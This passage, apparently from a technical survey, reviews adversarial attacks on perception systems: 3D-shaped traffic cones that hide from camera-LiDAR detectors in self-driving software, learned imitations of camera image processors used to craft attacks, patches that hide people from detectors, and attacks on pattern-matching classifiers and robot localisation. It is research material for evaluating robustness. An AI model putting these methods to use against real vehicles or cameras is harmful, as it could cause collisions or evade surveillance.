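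The targets were detection networks from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both run one network on the camera image and another on the LiDAR points, then merge the results with hand-written rules. Those rules are hard steps too, but the attack doesn't need to copy them, because no merging rule can recover an object that both networks miss. The attack therefore minimises the sum of the two networks' confidence scores. Cao and colleagues count it as successful only if both networks miss the object.

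MSF-ADV uses the tanh weights with μ = 100 and no linear part. It also computes the height features from the real height of each point, multiplied by its weight in the cell, instead of from fixed levels. This makes accurate weights even more important, since a point 1 m high with a weight of 0.504 would give a maximum height of about 0.5 m. (The printed formula takes the maximum over every point in the scan, including those with a weight of zero. If heights are measured from a sensor on the roof, a traffic cone lies entirely below zero, and the formula returns zero instead of its true height. A working version has to exclude points outside the cell.)

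MSF-ADV uses PGD with a fixed budget rather than relying on a penalty alone. No vertex may move more than 2 cm along any axis. For a traffic cone, the attack used nearly all of this budget, with movements along the three axes adding up to an average of 5.9 cm per vertex out of a possible 6 cm.

### Success rates and ablations

Cao and colleagues digitally inserted objects into 100 street scenes from KITTI, 7 m in front of the car, which is roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. They chose scenes in which the networks always detected the unaltered object, and tried four pairings of camera and LiDAR networks. Altered cones and benches went undetected in all 100 scenes on every pairing they were tested with, and an altered toy car large enough for a child went undetected in 91% to 97%. With a budget of 1 cm, the success rate for cones on Apollo's newest pairing fell to 93%, and with 0.5 cm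 to 76%.

They tested different values of μ on the same pairing, using 20 scenes. The middle column below gives the distance a point must move across a cell boundary for its weight to go from 1% to 99%. These distances are correct only if the software measures in metres, as the other settings suggest.

| μ | Width of the slope | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 cm | 75% |
| 100 | 4.6 cm | 100% |
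| 1,000 | 0.46 cm | 60% |

The width of the slope may explain this result. At μ = 10, the slope is so wide that the copy's counts are badly wrong. At μ = 1,000, the counts are almost exact, but only points within a few millimetres of a boundary have a useful gradient. At μ = 100, the slope is about as wide as the range over which a 2 cm budget can move a point. So the best sharpness seems to depend on the budget, as it did for the census network.

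As a baseline, random changes to the shape, of about the same average size, hid the cone in 8% of scenes. A second baseline, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradient, hid it in 9%, although it tried 2,000 shapes per scene compared with 1,000 for MSF-ADV. The evolutionary attack of 2019 had come much closer to the gradient attack, but it only had to fool the LiDAR, and it had no fixed limit on how far a vertex could move. The gradient matters much more with two sensors and a tight limit on vertex movement, because random variation then rarely finds a shape that works.

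A cone remained hidden at about 80% of positions between 5 and 35 m ahead without EOT, and at about 96% with it. Toy cars made for one pairing of networks also worked on the other pairings about 75% of the time.

Cao and colleagues then tried simple defences. Smoothing the camera and LiDAR data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection, but as in the tests on driving planners, the attack was not adapted to the smoothing. In a separate test with benches, retraining the camera network on attacked images reduced the success rate to 69%.

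### A printed cone and a simulated crash

The physical tests covered parts of the system separately. With a LiDAR on a real car, Apollo's version 2.5 network detected a printed 75 cm cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box in 84 of 99. The team then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a model road, with a traffic cone at 1:6.67 scale. Both networks missed an ordinary cone at 1 of 20 positions and the altered cone at 18. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors, well inside the 7 m braking distance. The effect therefore survives printing and real sensors, but the test did not check whether it does so at the distance where a car has to start braking.

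Cao and colleagues tested the complete Apollo 5.0 system in a driving simulator at 30 km/h, including the tracker, merging rules and planner, which the copy omits. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so the later steps never received a detection of it. All the runs used the same cone on the same single-lane road and differed only slightly, so they are closer to one scenario repeated 100 times than to 100 separate tests.

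The team did not try the attack on a real self-driving car, because of the cost and the danger. They also left open whether it would work on systems that merge camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network.

### Newer detectors

Many recent detectors do merge sensor data inside a network, and they also combine data from several moments. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted MSF-ADV to three of these detectors and compared it with their own attack. They digitally inserted a traffic cone into recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detector's score for the cone below 0.3. The table covers only placements where the unaltered cone scored at least 0.3.

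| Detector | Sensors | MSF-ADV, adapted | AdvMTO, shape | AdvMTO, colour | AdvMTO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | Camera and LiDAR | 72.5% | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |
| BEVFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 3.0% | 60.2% | 22.9% | 80.7% |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.9% | – | 85.5% | – |

AdvMTO's shape attack casts doubt on whether the 3% on BEVFusion shows that the detector is robust. Cui and colleagues did not use gradients for the shape, because the rendering and detection include discrete operations. They made 12 versions of the cone with different bulges, ran them through the real detector and kept the best. This search hid the cone in 60% of placements with a limit of 10 cm on each movement, while the adapted MSF-ADV could move each vertex by up to 20 cm along every axis. BEVFusion is therefore vulnerable to changes of shape that the gradient search failed to find. The adapted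 attack also had a harder task than the original, since it had to find one cone for all scenes instead of a new one for each.

BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR scan with nine earlier ones, a step the original MSF-ADV did not have to consider. Cui and colleagues found that an unaltered cone's average score rose from 0.33 when they inserted it only into the current scan to 0.44 when they rendered it separately in all ten. A copy that models only the current scan would therefore underestimate how easily the detector finds the object.

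*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) also avoids gradients. Its attack uses a language model to edit a text description of a pedestrian, turns the description into a 3D figure, and keeps each edit that lowers the detectors' scores. After 800 queries per scene, 64% of the figures escaped both a camera detector and MambaFusion, a detector that merges camera and LiDAR data. The figures can take almost any human-like form, so the attack has far more freedom than one that moves vertices by 2 cm.

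For comparison, Li and colleagues list MSF-ADV with a success rate of 18.6% on the camera detector, 44.2% on the fusion detector and 20.9% on both at once. The first and last figures can't describe the same trials, because any object that escapes both detectors also escapes the camera detector. Li and colleagues warn that the earlier attacks are not directly comparable with theirs.

Research on a related attack, in which an object on a car's roof hides the car from LiDAR, shows why a plain object is a necessary baseline. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that few studies in this field share their code or set-up. They compared optimised shapes with an ordinary sphere on five LiDAR detectors. On KITTI, the sphere lowered the detectors' average precision by 10% to 26%, while shapes produced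 with their best-performing loss lowered it by 17% to 44%. When they moved the same objects to simulated scenes, the sphere did the most damage on two of the five detectors.

Cheng and colleagues also printed one object and reported that it worked on a small car with a real LiDAR, but they give no success rate. The two 2026 studies inserted all their objects digitally, and none of the three groups tested a commercial vehicle.

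## Camera image processors: learning a copy of an unknown component

Apollo's source code is public, so its attackers could write a smooth version of each step by hand. But the chips that turn a camera sensor's readings into a picture are mostly trade secrets, leaving attackers no code to rewrite. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, trained a neural network to imitate two of these chips from examples and used its gradients to attack the chips. Their first copy produced convincing pictures, but attacks built on it often failed on the real chips.

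### What an image signal processor does

Each pixel of a camera sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. An image signal processor, or ISP, turns these raw readings into an ordinary colour image. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) lists the usual steps. The processor first corrects the colours for the lighting. Demosaicing then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. Finally, the processor removes noise, adjusts colour and tone, sharpens details and compresses the result.

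Several of these steps can alter an attacker's pattern. Noise removal may erase it, and sharpening may strengthen it. Many attacks don't account for parts of this chain, as Pesé (2024) notes in *SoK*, a review of camera security in self-driving cars.

Phan and colleagues studied two chips, the ARM Mali-C71 and Intel's Movidius Myriad 2. An attacker can feed in raw data and read the resulting picture, but the chip provides no derivatives. The attacker could estimate them by making many small changes to the input. According to Phan and colleagues, that takes a few thousand runs per image, and each run took three seconds on their equipment. At 3,000 runs, one image would take two and a half hours, and their 1,000 test images would take more than three months.

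### Training the copy

The copy begins with a simple demosaicing step. A U-Net follows, a type of network that shrinks an image to gather context from wide areas and then restores it to full size. Phan and colleagues trained it on 4,200 raw images, together with the pictures that the real chip made from them. Training minimised the ℓ1 loss, the average absolute difference between the copy's output and the chip's:

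L = (1 / (N·d)) Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h̃(xᵢ)‖₁,

where h is the real processor, h̃ is the copy, N is the number of images and d is the number of pixels in each. Ethan Tseng and colleagues had introduced such copies in 2019 for tuning a processor's settings.

The attacker knows the classifier g, a 101-layer network that receives the picture. Joining the learned copy h̃ to g gives g(h̃(x)), which is differentiable from the raw data x to the label. The attacker then uses PGD to search for a small change to x that leads to a particular wrong label, chosen at random for each image.

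For the test, Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 photographs from ImageNet on a monitor and took pictures of them with a camera. They added the changes directly to the camera's raw data, so this attacker needs access to the link between the sensor and the processor. Raw values run from 0 to 65,535, and the budget was 2,000, about the same share of the range as 8/255. The search took 30 steps of 50. These add up to only 1,500, so a value that the random start places at one end of the budget can't reach the other end, and a longer search might have succeeded more often. (The printed algorithm also omits the projection onto the budget and keeps values only within the valid range for an image. Taken literally, it would allow changes of up to 3,500.)

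### Similar pictures, different gradients

The copy's pictures looked much like the chip's, but Phan and colleagues found that in many cases PGD on the copy had a low success rate on the chip. A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Suppose the real processor computes

h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

and the copy has learned h̃(x) = x. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, or less than three brightness steps out of 255, which nobody would notice in a photograph. The copy's derivative is 1 everywhere. The real derivative is 1 + 2 cos(200x), which swings between −1 and 3 and is negative for a third of all inputs. For those inputs, a small PGD step based on the copy moves the real output in the wrong direction.

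A copy with more accurate outputs doesn't necessarily have a more accurate derivative. If the ripple were 0.001 sin(2000x), the largest error would be ten times smaller, but the derivative would still range from −1 to 3. The ℓ1 loss compares only outputs, so it barely penalises a copy for missing the ripple.

With a single pixel, the attacker could take a larger step, since raising x by 0.03 raises the real output by at least 0.01 regardless of the ripple. But an attack on a classifier combines slight changes to many pixels, and a small error at each one can add up to a large error in the classifier's score.

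The copy can also mislead an attacker because it is trained on ordinary photographs, which contain few patterns like those an attacker adds. Suppose a processor averages two neighbouring pixels whenever they differ by less than 0.05. A copy that never averages is exactly right at a sharp edge, and it is wrong by only 0.001 in a clear sky, where neighbours differ by perhaps 0.002. But if an attacker raises one sky pixel by 0.02 and lowers its neighbour by 0.02, the pattern passes through the copy unchanged, while the real processor erases it. Phan and colleagues saw something similar on their hardware. In a black area of the image, the ARM chip suppressed part of a pattern made for the Movidius chip.

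### Fine-tuning on the attacker's own patterns

Phan and colleagues repaired the gradients by training the copy further on the images they wanted to attack. They call the result a local proxy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take an image from the target set and choose a random budget, from one PGD step up to slightly more than the full budget.
2. Run PGD on the existing copy, aiming at a random wrong label.
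3. Send the altered raw image through the real chip and record the picture it produces.
4. Repeat this several times for every target image.
5. Continue training the copy on the original and altered images, using a much lower learning rate.

The loss still compares only outputs, but now at both x and x + δ. The difference between the two outputs gives the average slope in the direction δ, so a copy that matches both outputs must also have roughly the right slope between the two inputs. In the averaging example, the input of the new training pair contains a pattern that the chip removed. The copy has to learn to remove it too, which shrinks the misleading gradient.

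A raw image from this camera has 2.3 million values, so a few extra runs can correct the slope in only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. The method works because PGD on the old copy moves in directions similar to those the final attack will take. The correction holds only near the chosen images, and every new target requires more runs on the chip.

On both chips, the local copy's success rate was more than 12 percentage points higher than the original copy's at every budget tested. For up to 90% of the images, the classifier's confidence differed by less than 0.1 between the copy and the real pipeline. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the altered images, because the original copy had not trained on the target photographs. Fine-tuning on unaltered versions of those photographs would isolate the effect of the alterations.

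Using the copy only for the backward pass would also have been practical, since running the real chip in all 30 steps would take a minute and a half per image. The gradient would still come from the copy, so local training would probably still be useful.

Some attacks succeed with a much rougher copy. Li and Chen attacked the software that shrinks an image before classification. Shrinking may discard most pixels, so an attacker can alter the ones that are kept and make the small version show a different subject. Their copy of OpenISP, an open-source software processor, had no local fine-tuning, yet all 100 altered raw images received the intended label after shrinking. OpenISP may be easier to imitate than a commercial chip. The attack also tolerates more error in the copy, because the classifier receives a picture of the wrong animal and can still recognise it when the pixel values are slightly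 off.

### Fooling one camera and leaving the others alone

Phan and colleagues also attempted the harder task of altering a raw image so that it misleads only one of several cameras, all of which use the same classifier but different processors. A tester who checked the image with one of the other cameras would find nothing wrong.

Write f for the pipeline under attack, t for the wrong label and fᵢ for each of the other pipelines. The search minimises

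L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ λᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)),

where L is the cross-entropy. The first part is small when the attacked camera gives the wrong label. The second is smallest when every other camera gives the same probabilities as it did for the original image. Phan and colleagues set each weight λᵢ to 1 and used local copies in place of the processors. With the original copies, this attack had a low success rate even at large budgets.

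The table compares the selective attack with a plain one that uses only the first part of the loss. It includes two simple software processors, one that only demosaics and one that demosaics and then smooths the image while preserving edges. In the last column, an attack counts as successful only if the other cameras also kept their labels and their confidence changed by less than 0.15.

| Processor attacked | Plain attack, success | Plain attack, others misled | Selective attack, success | Selective attack, others misled | Success with others undisturbed |
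|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% | 87.6% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% | 88.9% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% | 91.4% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% | 92.1% |

Making the attack selective barely reduced its success on the targeted processor. The two software processors differ by a single filter, and 94.3% of the plain attacks on the smoothing version also misled the other one, while none of the selective attacks did.

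The selective attacks never succeeded against a software processor they were meant to spare, but they succeeded against a hardware one 4% to 5% of the time. This is probably because the attacker can use exact derivatives for the software but has only a learned copy of the hardware. If so, that rate is a rough measure of how much the copy still differed from the hardware after fine-tuning.

The 92% in the abstract of *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* is the selective success rate on the Movidius chip, which does not account for results on the other cameras. The conclusion reports a "targeted success rate" above 90%, but the paper defines that term to require that the other cameras stay undisturbed, and by that definition both chips fall just below 90%.

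### Attacking through the lens

In a second experiment, the attacker changed the picture on the monitor instead of the raw data. The copy had to imitate everything from the screen to the final image, including the lens and the sensor. Phan and colleagues compared a commercial Fujinon lens with a plastic three-element lens they had made, using the ARM chip with both. The budget was 0.08, about 20 brightness steps out of 255, to make up for the contrast the pattern loses on its way to the sensor.

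The selective attack misled the camera with the chosen lens about 90% of the time and the other camera less than 10% of the time. By the stricter measure, it succeeded for 82.6% of images on the Fujinon lens and 83.9% on the plastic one. Each lens's patterns had a distinctive mix of coarse and fine detail. Phan and colleagues infer that the attack exploits the levels of detail that one lens transmits better than the other.

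They also tested the attack with the camera left out of the copy, assuming, as most earlier attacks did, that the camera preserves the pattern. With the plastic lens, the ARM chip and the same budget, the success rate was 0.1%, compared with up to 95% when the copy included the camera. All of these tests used a camera on a tripod facing a monitor, so they provide little evidence about a printed pattern seen from changing angles and in changing light.

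### Image processing as a defence

If a camera's processing can ruin a pattern made without it, a defender might add such processing on purpose. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) proposed this defence, and Heide had also worked on the attack. A network, F, takes an ordinary image that may contain an attack and estimates the raw sensor data behind it. Two processors, a learned network G and a conventional chain of hand-written steps S, then each turn the raw data back into a picture. S has no usable derivative. The classifier receives a blend of 70% of G's picture and 30% of S's.

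The networks learned from 20,000 pairs of raw and processed photographs, none of them attacked. The idea is that raw data from real sensors has statistical regularities that an attacker's pattern lacks, so converting an image to that form removes the pattern. Replacing the real raw data with artificial raw data in training lowered accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 66.17% to 47.29%.

In the main tests, the attacker computed the pattern on the classifier alone, without knowing about the defence. At a budget of 2/255, the defended classifier kept 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.68% for the best of six rival defences. The preprocessing also outperformed its rivals in object detection and in labelling every pixel of a scene. These results measure resistance to an attacker who ignores the processing, and Phan and colleagues had already found that such an attacker may almost never succeed.

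In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a 101-layer classifier. The PGD rows use a budget of 2/255.

| Defence | What the attacker differentiated | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | PGD on the classifier only | 68.34% |
| G alone | PGD through the classifier and the defence | 3.68% |
| Complete | PGD through the classifier and the learned parts | 65.05% |
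| Complete | Everything, with backward-only substitution for hard steps | 14.28% |
| Complete, with random repetition | Everything, with backward-only substitution for hard steps | 38.85% |

A poor gradient is a more plausible explanation for the 65.05% accuracy than the one Zhang and colleagues give, that the non-differentiable processor S protects the classifier. G still supplies 70% of the picture, and when G works alone, an attacker who can differentiate it brings accuracy down to 3.68%. Mixing in 30% from another processor is unlikely to restore nearly all the lost accuracy. The fall to 14.28% under backward-only substitution also supports the poor-gradient explanation. The defence itself contains a backward substitute for S, because G also converts raw data to a picture and is differentiable.

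The last row of the table is for a modified defence that repeats the whole conversion a random number of times, up to about 20, and adds noise each time. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes an accurate copy hard to build. Their reported tests don't average the gradient over random draws (EOT), so 38.85% may be too optimistic. The main results table in *All You Need is RAW* lists 38.85% in the same row as 68.34%, although the two figures come from different versions of the defence. The modified version keeps 63.79% in the ordinary PGD test.

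### One pattern for every camera

An attacker evading surveillance usually doesn't know which camera is in use. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a printed patch that hides the person carrying it from a detector, whatever the camera. They cite the defence of Zhang and colleagues as evidence that image processing weakens attacks, and they designed the patch to withstand it. Their differentiable copy of an ISP has six adjustable settings for noise removal, colour and tone. The search alternates between improving the patch and changing the settings to make the patch fail.

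The copy, trained on 2,270 examples from a software simulator, imitated none of the six real cameras in the test. The patch hid the person in 90% to 100% of the 20 photographs from each camera.

| Method | Success on six cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No camera copy | 55–85% | 70.0% |
| Camera copy, random settings | 50–80% | 68.3% |
| Camera copy, worst settings | 90–100% | 95.8% |

Adding the copy with random settings brought no improvement. The gain came from searching for the settings that weakened the patch most. This suggests that when the camera is unknown, covering the worst of many possible processors matters more than copying one accurately. However, each method was tested with only one patch, so chance differences between patches could explain part of the gap. Training the detector on such patches reduced the physical attack's success rate to zero.

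*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) likewise simulates a camera's processing while designing light patterns to project onto a face, so that the patterns still deceive face recognition under different imaging conditions.

A learned copy isn't always necessary. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) uses a short hand-written model to generate realistic dark images. The model demosaics the image, multiplies the colours by fixed factors to correct them, and then applies a brightness curve. Every step has a simple formula, but the model omits noise removal and sharpening, where commercial chips are likely to differ most.

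### Attacks that need no copy

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, exploit the processor without computing a gradient through it to disguise AI-generated pictures as photographs. An invertible network converts a picture to raw data, they add realistic sensor noise, and the network converts it back. This takes only tens of milliseconds, and detectors of fake images then tend to accept the picture. They report a higher success rate than gradient attacks, and argue that those attacks fit one detector too closely to work on others.

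*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on cameras that take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one picture. The merging step relies on the light staying roughly constant. A pulsed lamp adds more light to some exposures than to others, which can make the merged picture darker than if the lamp had been off. The attacker needs neither a copy of the processor nor any knowledge of how it merges the exposures.

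The effect varied widely across eight cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames became extremely dark, and on a Wyze security camera about a third did. Other devices produced glare or brighter pictures. In a test with a stationary driving-assistance camera, the area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames. Unlike Phan and colleagues, Domeke and colleagues had no copy, so they could not steer the picture towards a particular mistake. They also tested a defence that discards an inconsistent exposure before merging. It caught all 756 corrupted exposures, but they ran it in their own reconstruction software, not in a commercial chip.

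*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) places the attack on the lens or its cover, where a small scratch disturbs depth estimates and looks like ordinary wear.

Some manufacturers now use neural networks to process images. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who has tampered with such a network can make it remove a person from the picture. A learned processor would also be differentiable, so an attacker who obtained its parameters could run PGD through the real component without training a copy.

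## Systems that match an input to stored patterns

The camera attackers could not see inside the chips, so they trained an imitation of them. An attacker who knows how a system works can also soften its own rule. Systems that compare an input with stored patterns and choose the best match are good test cases for this, because their rule is usually short enough to write down. Three papers from 2026 attack such systems: a classifier that learns categories from a stream of examples, a classifier built from lookup tables, and a robot that finds its position by searching a database of images. None of them compares a softened rule with a trained imitation of the same system, but older work on nearest-neighbour classifiers does.

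### Fuzzy ARTMAP and the softened choice of category

Fuzzy ARTMAP, a classifier from 1992, learns from each training example once and then discards it. It stores categories, each belonging to one class. A category is a box in input space, with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) attacks the classifier with PGD.

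To compare an input x with the categories, the classifier joins x and 1 − x into one code, I. A category's weights w hold its lower limits, followed by one minus its upper limits. Its score is

T = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|),

where ∧ takes the smaller of the two numbers at each position, the bars add up the result, and α is a small constant (0.001 here). The score is almost 1 for an input inside the box and falls as the pixels move outside the limits. The category with the highest score wins if it also passes a test of how closely it matches the input. If it fails, the classifier tries another category. During training, the winning box grows just enough to include the new example. If the winner belongs to the wrong class, the classifier searches for another category or creates one.

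Suppose an input has two pixels, both 0.5. Category A's box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first pixel and from 0.3 to 0.5 for the second. Category B, from another class, is the single point (0.7, 0.5). A scores 0.937 and B scores 0.900, so A wins. Raising the first pixel to 0.54 changes A's score to 0.912 and B's to 0.920, so B wins.

These scores already have useful derivatives, so the main obstacle is the choice of winner. The attack, WB-Softmax, replaces that choice with a softmax and adds up the weights of all the categories in each class:

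p_c = Σ_{j in class c} exp(T_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(T_k/τ).

PGD then maximises −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The temperature τ is 0.01, so the sharpness β is 100. The loss omits the matching test. Otherwise the attack resembles the usual one on a neural classifier, which also ignores the final argmax and works on the softmax weights.

### Does the relaxation have to follow the native rule?

Cairns and colleagues compared WB-Softmax with PGD on two unrelated convolutional networks, one trained to have smaller gradients so that attacks on it would transfer better. They also ran Square, an attack that queries the real classifier up to 5,000 times per image and needs no gradient. The table gives success rates on images that the classifier labelled correctly, with a budget of 0.35, more than a third of the brightness range.

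| Attack | USPS digits | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Softmax | 100% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| Transfer, ordinary network | 97% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Transfer, smaller gradients | 98% | 19% | 84% | 26% |
| Square | 64% | 28% | 61% | 80% |

Cairns and colleagues conclude from such results that a meaningful white-box test needs a relaxation aligned with the system's native decision rule. The table supports a weaker claim, because the two networks were trained on the labels of the training images rather than on ARTMAP's answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a network trained to imitate ARTMAP would do. On the letters, Square used no relaxation and still succeeded far more often than either transfer attack, so access to the real classifier probably explains part of the relaxation-based attack's advantage. Cairns and colleagues also report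 that the smooth loss beat an attack through the hard choice, but they give only a tick for each dataset, without numbers.

Even when the copy followed the native rule, the attack's success depended on the softmax temperature τ. On USPS, with a budget of 0.20, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the success rate from 93.8% to 54.1%. At a budget of 0.35, the attack with τ = 0.1 succeeded on 93.0% of images, a lower rate than either transfer attack in the table, though on a smaller sample. The classifier had about 6,000 categories, and a softmax with a high τ spreads its weight over many that have no chance of winning, as it does in the planners with thousands of paths.

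The transfer attacks were most misleading when used to rank defences. One defence generates attacked images using the finished classifier, then trains the classifier further on them. Averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, this raised accuracy on USPS under the ordinary transfer attack from 48.4% to 63.8%, the best result of any defence. Under WB-Softmax, it lowered accuracy from 21.7% to 12.6%, the worst result. The further training moved the boundaries that the images were made to cross, so the images became out of date. A better defence attacks the current classifier throughout training, first mildly and then strongly, and trains only on the attacks that succeed. Under WB-Softmax, it had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, 3 to 17 percentage points above no defence.

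### Weightless networks: flat scores as well as a hard choice

A weightless neural network replaces multiplication by weights with lookups in tables, so it can run on small devices with little computation. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies WiSARD, the best-known design. WiSARD first gives each pixel a thermometer code, with one bit for each threshold. It then distributes the bits among groups of 48 in a fixed random pattern and uses each group as an address in a table. Every class has its own 50 tables. Training writes a 1 in a class's tables at each address that an example of that class produces. To classify an image, the network counts how many of each class's tables contain a 1 at the image's addresses and picks the class with the highest count.

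Replacing the final argmax with a softmax would not produce a gradient here, because changing a pixel has no effect on the counts until the pixel crosses a threshold. Coutinho and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee that if the budget allows q addresses to change, a lead of more than 2q tables is safe. The correct class can lose at most q tables, and a rival can gain at most q. With five changeable addresses, a lead of 11 tables is enough. They use the bound mainly to explain their results, not to certify individual images.

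The gradient attack targeted an ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce WiSARD's scores, and could change each pixel by at most 0.15. A second attack used simulated annealing, which needs no gradient. It repeatedly picks a pixel and moves it just across the next threshold. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks, and occasionally even if it doesn't, which helps it escape local optima. This attack could make up to 5,000 attempts per image, and the total change could have a Euclidean length of at most 3.

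The table gives results on MNIST digits. The transfer rates count only images that had already fooled the imitation, which were 89% to 95% of those tried. The last column counts only digits that WiSARD had classified correctly.

| Bits per pixel | Pixels that a change of 0.15 can recode | PGD, transfer | Best of four gradient attacks, transfer | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 60.2% |
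| 2 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 17.1% | 31.0% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 30.8% | 39.7% | 94.8% |

The different limits explain part of the gap. In these images 81% of the pixels are black, and with fewer than six bits, a change of 0.15 can't lift a black pixel over the lowest threshold. Simulated annealing has no limit per pixel, and a total change of length 3 is enough to lift 36 black pixels over the single threshold at 0.5, or about 440 over the lowest of six thresholds. The low transfer rates at one to four bits may therefore be due more to the limit of 0.15 than to the imitation. At six bits every pixel can change its code, yet the best attack on the imitation still failed to transfer for 60% of the images. Running simulated annealing with the limit of 0.15 would give a fairer comparison.

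The imitation probably fails because it takes raw pixels as input and responds slightly to every small change. PGD then uses much of its budget on changes that don't alter the tables' input. The attacker knows where the thresholds are, so a better imitation could take the thermometer code as its input, with a ramp or sigmoid in place of each threshold.

An attacker could make the lookups in these networks differentiable too, by having each table return a number that rises smoothly as the address approaches the nearest stored pattern, although Coutinho and colleagues write that direct white-box gradient attacks are not applicable to these networks. With 60,000 training images and 50 tables per class, there are at most three million patterns to compare, which a graphics card can handle.

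The position of the thresholds also affects accuracy under noise. BTHOWeN, a related network, places each pixel's thresholds close together where its training values were most common. Random changes of 0.1 reduced its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else the same, its accuracy under the same noise was 94.3%.

In a separate test, Coutinho and colleagues used WiSARD to detect attacks in records of network traffic. A one-step attack computed on an imitation of WiSARD made WiSARD classify 48% of malicious records as normal, compared with 32% for random changes of the same size. The altered records may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

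### Robot localisation by nearest centroid

A robot can find its position by comparing its camera image with a database of images from known places. A network turns each image into a descriptor, a list of numbers that is similar for views of the same place. Product quantisation shortens the descriptors to make the search faster. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) describes a system whose descriptors have 4,096 numbers. The system splits each descriptor into eight parts and replaces each part with the nearest of 256 stored centroids, which are typical values for that part. Each choice takes 8 bits, so 64 bits represent the whole image.

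Li and Shang soften the choice with a softmax over the centroids c_k:

p_k = exp(β⟨f, c_k⟩) / Σ_j exp(β⟨f, c_j⟩),

where f is one part of the descriptor and ⟨f, c_k⟩ is its inner product with the centroid, a measure of similarity. They set β to 10. (They call it a temperature and write it as τ, but it multiplies the scores, unlike the τ of WB-Softmax.) If p holds the weights for the original image and p̂ those for the altered one, the two losses are:

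- The peak loss, −log p̂_b, grows as the original centroid b loses weight.
- The distribution loss, −Σ p_k log p̂_k, grows as the weights in general move away from their original values.

The second loss is there because reducing one centroid's weight may only move the choice to a very similar centroid, which hardly affects the search.

Suppose there are only two centroids, A and B, with original weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/p̂_k), which measures how far the new weights are from the original ones.

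| New weight on A | Real choice | Peak loss | Distribution loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no change) | A | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | B | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | B | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

The divergence always equals the distribution loss minus 0.50, a constant that depends only on the original image, so maximising one maximises the other. Li and Shang make a sign error when they state that *minimising* the distribution loss maximises the divergence. An attacker who followed their formula would push the weights back to 0.8 and 0.2. The error carries over into their complete loss, which they also minimise. Its other term correctly falls as the descriptor moves away from its original value, so the two terms as printed work against each other. The attack did work, so the software probably uses the right sign, but the descriptor term may instead explain the attack's success.

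Even with the right sign, the distribution loss has zero gradient at the start. Its derivative with respect to the similarity score of centroid k is β(p̂_k − p_k), which is zero for the unaltered image, as is the derivative of the descriptor term. An attacker who uses only these two terms must therefore start from a random point, whereas the peak loss has a nonzero gradient from the start.

Li and Shang tested the attack with a budget of 8/255 and 100 rounds. The table shows the share of queries whose best match was within 25 m of the true position, for one network on images of Pittsburgh.

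| Code length | No attack | Plain PGD | Peak loss | Distribution loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 81.7% | 51.2% | 43.1% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
| 32 bits | 85.2% | 59.6% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| 64 bits | 87.5% | 65.4% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 54.8% |

(Their text gives 36.9% as the result for 32 bits, but that figure belongs to 16 bits.)

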